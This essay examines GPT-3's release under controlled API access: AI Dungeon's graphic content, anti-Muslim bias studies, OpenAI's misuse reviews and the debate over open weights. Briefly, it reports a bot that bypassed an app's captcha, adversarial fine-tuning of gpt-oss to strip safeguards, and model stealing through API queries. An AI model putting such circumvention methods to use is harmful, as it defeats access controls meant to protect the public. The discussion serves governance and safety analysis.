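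Red teaming should have caught the graphic content in AI Dungeon. A magazine reporter had found some in one session, and players had been publicly describing the worst of it since before the game used GPT-3. OpenAI either did not red-team the game or did not act on what it found.

Monitoring eventually worked, giving OpenAI evidence about private stories that no outsider could have gathered. Latitude had to respond because its game depended on OpenAI's servers. But the system that found the stories was new in April, so the "active" monitoring described in the March post had apparently been missing them.

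### Two earlier warnings

Outsiders had found other weaknesses before the March post. In autumn 2020, a GPT-3 bot using the Reddit account thegentlemetre posted about once a minute for more than a week on a forum with over 30 million users. The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020) describes its reply to a question for people who had once been suicidal. The bot wrote that its parents and teachers had kept it alive, and the reply received 157 upvotes and some heartfelt answers.

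Philip Winston, a writer, noticed the account's speed and suspected GPT-3. Another Reddit user recognised the style of Philosopher AI, an app built on the model. Its developer, Murat Ayfer, told Gizmodo that someone had reverse-engineered the iPhone app to skip its captcha, a test to keep out automated programs. Neither report says whether OpenAI had approved the app, so the episode is better evidence about user verification than about review. A limit of 50 requests a day per user would have stopped the bot within an hour. Philosopher AI's six-paragraph cap on answers hardly slowed the bot and mainly helped people identify it.

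The second warning was about bias. In January 2021, Abid, Farooqi and Zou, in *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, had the largest GPT-3 model continue the text "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times. They counted a continuation as violent if it contained a word such as "bomb", "kill" or "shot" from a set list. By this measure 66% were violent, compared with about 13 to 15% when the prompt said "Christians" instead.

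The list overcounts somewhat because it matches parts of words, so "ax" also catches "relax". It can also match harmless phrases, such as "two shots of vodka" in one of the paper's sample continuations. But the researchers applied the same list to every religion, so these errors are unlikely to explain a gap of 50 percentage points. With only 100 continuations, the margin of error is roughly nine points either way.

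Abid and colleagues also asked GPT-3 to complete the analogy "audacious is to boldness as Muslim is to". It completed it with "terrorist" or a related word 23% of the time. With "Jewish" in place of "Muslim", it gave "money" 5% of the time. Putting a compliment such as "Muslims are hard-working" before the original prompt reduced the share of violent completions from 66% to 46% across 50 positive adjectives, and to 20% with the six most effective. But those adjectives also changed the subject of the stories, which were often about money after "Muslims are luxurious".

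OpenAI's content filter was poorly suited to this kind of bias. It judged one text at a time, but the bias appears only when someone compares many stories. A single violent story may be an acceptable thriller. If the filter had blocked the violent stories, people writing about Muslims would have had more of their text blocked than people writing about Christians.

Dynamically Typed's *GPT-3*, a blog post about OpenAI's announcement, mentioned the Abid study at the time. Its writer had tried the beta and found the filter reassuring, but the post wrongly implies that the filter ran automatically.

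Later models improved on the original test but not on harder ones. *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2023) found only a weak bias in InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. But violent continuations became several times more frequent when the prompts used common Muslim names instead of the word "Muslim". ChatGPT showed a much stronger bias with either kind of prompt. *MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) tested six frontier models on simulated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending. On identical evidence, outcomes for Muslim and non-Muslim cases differed by 9 to 22 percentage points.

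### OpenAI's second look

On 3 March 2022, OpenAI published a more candid assessment, *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, with Adler among its eight authors. It says that the company had stopped "hundreds of actors" from misusing GPT-3. This was the first indication of scale, but it was vague, because an actor could be a developer, a developer's customer or an organised group. The number also includes only those OpenAI caught.

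OpenAI had prepared mainly for influence operations, in which governments or political groups secretly try to sway public opinion, and had built its rules and detection systems around risks like this. In practice it also encountered spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies, which it had either not foreseen or not expected to be so common. The review doesn't name AI Dungeon, but it lists erotic content among the outputs OpenAI had found to correlate with misuse.

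OpenAI had limited the length of generated text because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. A footnote reports that, after a pilot study, OpenAI concluded that the limits "had little effect on policy violations" and that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be the greater danger. OpenAI gives no numbers. It ran such pilots with a small number of customers, who may have been better behaved than average, so the result might not hold for everyone.

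OpenAI also admits it was slow to deal with some misuse for which it had no clear policy. That fits Latitude's account of spring 2021, and Adler recalls that OpenAI debated for months before banning erotic uses.

OpenAI also admitted that it had filtered toxic text out of GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it might have, because it had regarded the model as "an internal research artifact rather than a production system". This is relevant to both AI Dungeon and the Abid study, because a model learns its associations from its training data. Reviewers and filters then had to deal with tendencies that OpenAI could have reduced before it had any customers.

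### Learning from customers

OpenAI argues in its defence that it could not have learned these things without releasing the model. The output limits, for example, had seemed sensible in theory, but OpenAI learned they were weak by watching customers work without them. It had also forecast the wrong kinds of misuse, and academic tests often didn't resemble the problems it saw in practice. It therefore recommends starting with a small group of users, studying what happens, then expanding.

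The argument is much weaker for AI Dungeon. Players had reported the problem publicly while the game still ran on the older model, so OpenAI could have learned about it from Reddit before July 2020. The game was also more than a small trial. Access to the API was restricted, but anyone could play the game, and OpenAI reported on its website that more than 20,000 people did so each day.

Most of the people harmed while these lessons were being learned had not agreed to take part. Some players lost their accounts because of text the model wrote, and others had their stories posted on 4chan. Building better filters also requires people to label disturbing text. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 450* records that workers in Nairobi reported lasting psychological trauma after labelling graphic passages for classifiers used in ChatGPT. They alleged low pay and inadequate support, and their employer,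 Sama, disputed at least some of this. In June 2022 OpenAI and two other AI companies recommended high standards for such workers' conditions, including the right to refuse a task.

Without releasing GPT-3, OpenAI might have kept preparing for the wrong problem, so these failures don't show that it should have withheld the model. But a company that justifies a release by what it will learn has a stronger duty to publish the results, including how many people its mistakes affected.

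### What OpenAI publishes now

In its 2022 review, OpenAI said it was "actively exploring opportunities" to share statistics on safety incidents that year. It seems never to have published them for GPT-3.

Since early 2024 OpenAI has published reports on groups it has caught misusing its models. The February 2026 edition, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, consists of case studies, mostly of scams and covert influence operations. In October 2026 OpenAI described a Russian operation that ran a fake think tank in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian, Iranian ChatGPT Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them using its models to produce the campaign material.

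Such reports explain how an operation worked and may help other companies recognise it. But OpenAI chooses which cases to include, and the reports don't show how common misuse is or whether it is increasing. Much of the coverage is about influence operations, although OpenAI had learned by 2022 that it had underestimated more mundane abuse.

OpenAI does publish counts in some areas. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearing house, for January to June 2026. This counts reports rather than incidents, since OpenAI may file several about the same user or piece of content, as it explained in its report for early 2025. It also publishes content moderation figures for the European Union, where the Digital Services Act requires them. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* accompanies the 2025 figures.

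Adler argued in his 2025 essay that OpenAI should report regularly on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter. OpenAI had just released figures on signs of suicidal thoughts and psychosis among ChatGPT users, and he objected that it gave no earlier figures for comparison. A year later, on 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter but gave no breakdown, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that OpenAI also gave no earlier figure for comparison this time. The number could have risen because more users were making threats, because OpenAI was detecting more of them, or because it had lowered its threshold for calling the police. OpenAI plans to start regular reports in early 2027.

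## Why OpenAI sold access and kept the weights

OpenAI could demand changes to AI Dungeon because GPT-3 stayed on servers the company controlled. In the FAQ to its June 2020 launch post, OpenAI gives three reasons for choosing this arrangement over publishing the weights. The March 2021 post does not explain the choice.

The first reason is that sales would help pay for research, safety and policy work. The second is that running such large models takes so much expertise and money that only larger companies could have used the weights, whereas smaller ones could use an API. The third is that OpenAI could not predict what people would do with the models, so it wanted control over access: it could start small, broaden access over time and withdraw it if a use proved harmful.

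OpenAI had handled GPT-2, the 1.5-billion-parameter predecessor of GPT-3, differently, releasing it for download in stages. In February 2019 it published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would generate "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", according to a statement quoted in fast.ai's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). It released larger versions later that year. Shevlane calls this a very imprecise way of controlling use, because the smaller versions were worse at harmless tasks too. OpenAI also could not take back a version once people had downloaded it, so it had no way to switch off AI Dungeon when the game ran on GPT-2.

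### What nine months of results can show

The review contains no revenue figure to test the first reason. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies by Ben Cottier, estimates that the computing cost of developing GPT-3 was $49 million, including experiments and failed attempts. The reported revenue of $28 million for 2022 would cover a bit more than half of that, before the cost of staff and of running the service. But the estimate's 90% range is $15 million to $130 million, so the revenue could be from about a fifth of the computing cost to nearly double it. The API brought in money, but probably not enough to fund a much larger successor.

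If OpenAI had published the weights, it could still have earned some of this income by charging to run the model, but other companies could have run it too and undercut its price.

The second reason has better support. Many developers using the API had no technical background and could not have set up a 175-billion-parameter model. Tens of thousands of people were already building on the API in March 2021. Rethink Priorities estimates that even by 2022, only hundreds to thousands had the skill and resources to run such a model independently.

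However, small firms could have rented access to an open model from a company that ran it, instead of running it themselves. This later happened with GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model that EleutherAI (2022) pointed people to on GooseAI, a commercial service. Competition might also have made access cheaper. Rethink Priorities estimates that generating 150 million words cost $4,000 through OpenAI's API in 2022, and $240 in computing for someone running BLOOM, an open model of similar size. At Davinci's March 2021 price, the API bill would have been $12,000. Running BLOOM also took about three months of work by a very good computer science graduate, but a hosting company could have spread that cost over many customers.

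OpenAI used its control over GPT-3 to withdraw access or threaten to, most visibly with AI Dungeon. How much harm this prevented is unclear, because some of the people OpenAI stopped may have gone elsewhere. Nobody released an open model as capable as GPT-3 during those nine months, so misuse of the API could not be compared with misuse of a similar open model. Later comparisons are also difficult, because companies can't see what people do with weights they have downloaded. An open model can therefore appear to be misused less than an API whose provider looks for misuse and reports it.

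### Structured access

Shevlane calls OpenAI's approach "structured access," which means letting people use an AI system under conditions that prevent them from using it harmfully or getting around those conditions. He treats GPT-3 as an early example, while acknowledging that OpenAI's motives were partly commercial.

Restricting how a model is used takes two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what. A developer who doesn't want a model to give medical diagnoses could remove medical text from its training data, or vet users and turn away those who want diagnoses. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model or building their own version. Without them, the use controls are easy to get around, since anyone with the weights could train the model on medical text and offer it to everyone the developer had turned away. OpenAI's production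 review and monitoring were use controls, and OpenAI could enforce them because it kept the weights.

Shevlane's main argument is that a model is both information and a tool. An API lets people use the tool in limited ways without learning enough to recreate it. Developers who publish the information can't limit its use in this way, as Microsoft researchers discovered with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model but left out the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was useless without that code, but users who found a replacement online had a fully working chatbot.

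An API also makes mistakes easier to correct. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* relates this to the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that by the time people understand a technology's effects, they can no longer reverse them. A developer who has kept the weights can still restrict a model's uses or withdraw it.

### Who decides, and who depends on the decision

Critics object that structured access concentrates power in the developer, which also has a commercial interest in its decisions. Shevlane replies that outsiders can govern access. Governments could set rules on what developers offer and to whom, or require them to let researchers study their models. A neutral third party could decide which applications to permit.

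He also doubts that publishing weights spreads power very evenly. People who download a model can use it as they like, but they gain no say in how others use it. Some tools mainly help those who are already powerful. For example, an employee can't ask to use an AI surveillance system on the boss, even if the software is freely available.

These arguments are reasonable defences of structured access, but weaker defences of what OpenAI did. Shevlane proposed outside governance, whereas OpenAI wrote the rules for GPT-3, judged the applications and later abolished production review, all on its own authority.

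Researchers had a more practical complaint. They could study GPT-3's behaviour through the API, as Abid and colleagues did when they measured its bias against Muslims, but they could not inspect the model itself. In *OPT*, for example, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) found that a model they had built at Meta was much better than GPT-3 at detecting hate speech in most of the tests. They suggested that their training data might have helped, or that the API might include safety mechanisms that the original GPT-3 lacked. They could have tested the second explanation if they had had GPT-3's weights.

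The licence to Microsoft makes OpenAI's position look less consistent. In September 2020, three months after explaining why it would not publish the weights, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's products and services. Microsoft's announcement described the licence as exclusive, but OpenAI said it would not affect API customers, so other companies could still use GPT-3. Still, one of the largest companies in the world got special terms, although OpenAI had presented the API as a way to help smaller businesses.

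The licence is easier to reconcile with the other two reasons. It presumably brought in money, and a contract with one identifiable company carries less risk of misuse than a public download. In its announcement, OpenAI didn't disclose the price, whether Microsoft received a copy of the weights, or whether Microsoft's products had to pass the same review as everyone else's.

Customers also depend on a service that OpenAI can withdraw for reasons unrelated to safety. On 20 March 2023 OpenAI announced that it would shut down Codex, its models for writing computer code, on 23 March. Its records list a second shutdown, in January 2024, for one of the four Codex models, so some people presumably kept or regained access to it. OpenAI gave six months' notice before closing GPT-3's original models, also in January 2024, and a year's notice that their replacements, babbage-002 and davinci-002, would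 close on 28 September 2026.

OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or legal compliance requires less. Preview models may get only two weeks. Notice gives businesses time to switch, but doesn't help researchers who need the old model. Unless OpenAI makes an exception, nobody outside the company can now repeat the Abid study on the version of GPT-3 it tested, whereas anyone who saved a copy of GPT-2 can still run it.

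OpenAI is also withdrawing self-service fine-tuning. Shevlane hoped API customers would get some of the benefits of open weights if developers let them modify models under supervision. OpenAI did let customers fine-tune GPT-3, but it closed self-service fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers won't be able to start new training either.

### How long it took others to catch up

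OpenAI's control over GPT-3 was most useful while people had no good alternative. In October 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss the model. Some participants guessed that developers might have only six to nine months before others could reproduce their results (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*).

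That was a good guess about wealthy competitors. Rethink Priorities dates Gopher, a better model from Google's sister company DeepMind, to December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper. But DeepMind kept Gopher's weights too, and an open model of GPT-3's size took much longer to appear.

Much of the early work on open models came from EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who met on the chat platform Discord. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, write that it began in July 2020 to make a public replication of GPT-3. EleutherAI (2021) dates the release of its first GPT-Neo models to 21 March 2021, four days before OpenAI's review. The group had kept the models on its hard drives for months because its members saw them as proofs of concept and were more concerned with fixing problems in their code.

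| Open model | Parameters | Weights released | Full months after the GPT-3 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | up to 2.7 billion | March 2021 | 9 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | June 2021 | 12 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | February 2022 | 20 |
| OPT-175B | 175 billion | May 2022, to approved researchers | 23 |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | July 2022 | 25 |

The last two rows give the actual gap for a model of GPT-3's size. Meta gave OPT-175B only to researchers who applied. Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022) announced BLOOM, which more than 1,000 researchers had worked on. Anyone could download it after accepting a licence that restricted some uses. But models of similar size can differ in ability. OPT-175B was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests. In November 2022, Rethink Priorities was still 90% confident that no freely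 downloadable model was indisputably better than GPT-3.

The gap was much shorter for OpenAI's smaller models. EleutherAI said that GPT-J performed about as well as Curie, the second-largest model in the API. In figures EleutherAI published later, GPT-J was within about one percentage point of Curie on six of seven language tests and far behind on the seventh. The API's revenue suggests that models smaller than Davinci produced a large part of its output. So an open substitute for much of what OpenAI sold may have existed within a year of the API's launch.

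Davinci kept its lead for longer because a similar model was expensive to train and people with experience of training models on this scale were hard to find. Rethink Priorities estimates that davinci's final training run cost OpenAI about $12 million in computing. Two years later, with better hardware, the equivalent run for OPT-175B cost Meta about $1.7 million.

Google and DeepMind already had the money, computers and engineers to train a model like GPT-3 but, according to Rethink Priorities, they didn't know how useful one would be until OpenAI published its paper. Keeping the weights private therefore did little to slow the richest competitors. It mainly affected people who could use a finished model but couldn't afford to train one, including university researchers and spammers.

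### EleutherAI's case for release

In *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, EleutherAI gives three arguments for publishing weights. First, some safety research requires them, especially interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. Second, the GPT-3 paper had already done more than 99% of the damage by showing that anyone with enough money could build such a model. Third, propaganda is an old problem that society has to learn to resist, so keeping language models scarce gives a false sense of security. The essay compares language models to Photoshop, which people learned to live with.

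The research argument has held up best. Zhang and colleagues gave similar reasons for releasing OPT, and their own difficulty with the API illustrates the problem. EleutherAI also argued that models of this size were safe enough to study because GPT-3 had existed for some time without a catastrophe. GPT-3's record is reasonable evidence about catastrophes, but it is less reassuring about spam and abusive stories, which OpenAI found people were using GPT-3 to produce.

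The second argument exaggerates how easily others could copy GPT-3. EleutherAI wrote that if "a bunch of random volunteers" could build such a model, almost anyone could. But the volunteers' largest model had 20 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3, and Rethink Priorities found no publicly known model in GPT-3's class that independent groups, universities or very small companies had built on their own in the first two years. OpenAI's choice to withhold or release the weights therefore still mattered for anyone without millions of dollars.

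EleutherAI agreed with OpenAI that some models were too risky to publish, but thought GPT-3 was well below that level. It wrote that it would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with one quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do.

### OpenAI's open models of 2025

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open language models since GPT-2. Sam Altman said the company wanted to get AI "into the hands of the most people possible" (Fortune, 2025).

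OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) says that open models help smaller organisations and emerging markets that may lack the budget for proprietary ones. In 2020 the company had used the needs of smaller organisations as an argument for the API. Technical progress explains much of the change. BLOOM needed about eight high-end processors. The larger gpt-oss model fits on one, because it has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion of them for each token. The smaller model needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which some personal computers have. OpenAI also wanted to let customers keep sensitive data on their own machines and to spread AI made in the United States.

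The worry about control remains. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could remove the models' safeguards and that OpenAI could not revoke access. So before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss as an attacker might, to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system.

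The resulting models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" risk threshold in both areas. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored close to the maliciously trained version. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what attackers could already do.

This is far more evidence than OpenAI offered about GPT-3's risks in 2020 or 2021, and three outside groups of experts reviewed the method. But attackers can keep working on the published weights for years, using techniques that did not exist when OpenAI ran its tests. The fine-tuning experiments did not cover the everyday misuse that OpenAI had seen with GPT-3, such as spam. The comparison with other open models could also justify a long series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last.

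OpenAI continued to sell access to its models. It said gpt-oss-120b was nearly as good at reasoning as o4-mini, one of its smaller commercial models. It kept the weights of its stronger models private.

Keeping weights private now seems to delay comparable open models by less time than it did with GPT-3. Epoch AI, a research group, found that since January 2026 the best open models had been about four months behind the best closed ones on its index of general ability. Another 2026 analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret. The secret tests may be the better guide, because developers can't train their models on the questions. These gaps aren't directly comparable with the 25 months for BLOOM, which is how long it took to match GPT-3's size. But a company that withholds a model to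 give society time to prepare can probably expect a delay of months rather than years.

An API can also help competitors catch up. Shevlane describes "model stealing", in which someone sends a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. The copier doesn't get the original weights, but may get a model that behaves similarly on the kinds of questions asked. Shevlane suggests limiting how many questions each user can send, but a limit strict enough to stop a patient copier would also affect ordinary businesses. Copying is also hard to spot in heavy traffic. For example, someone who collected a million words a day from OpenAI's API in March 2021 would have received about one in every 4,500 words it produced.
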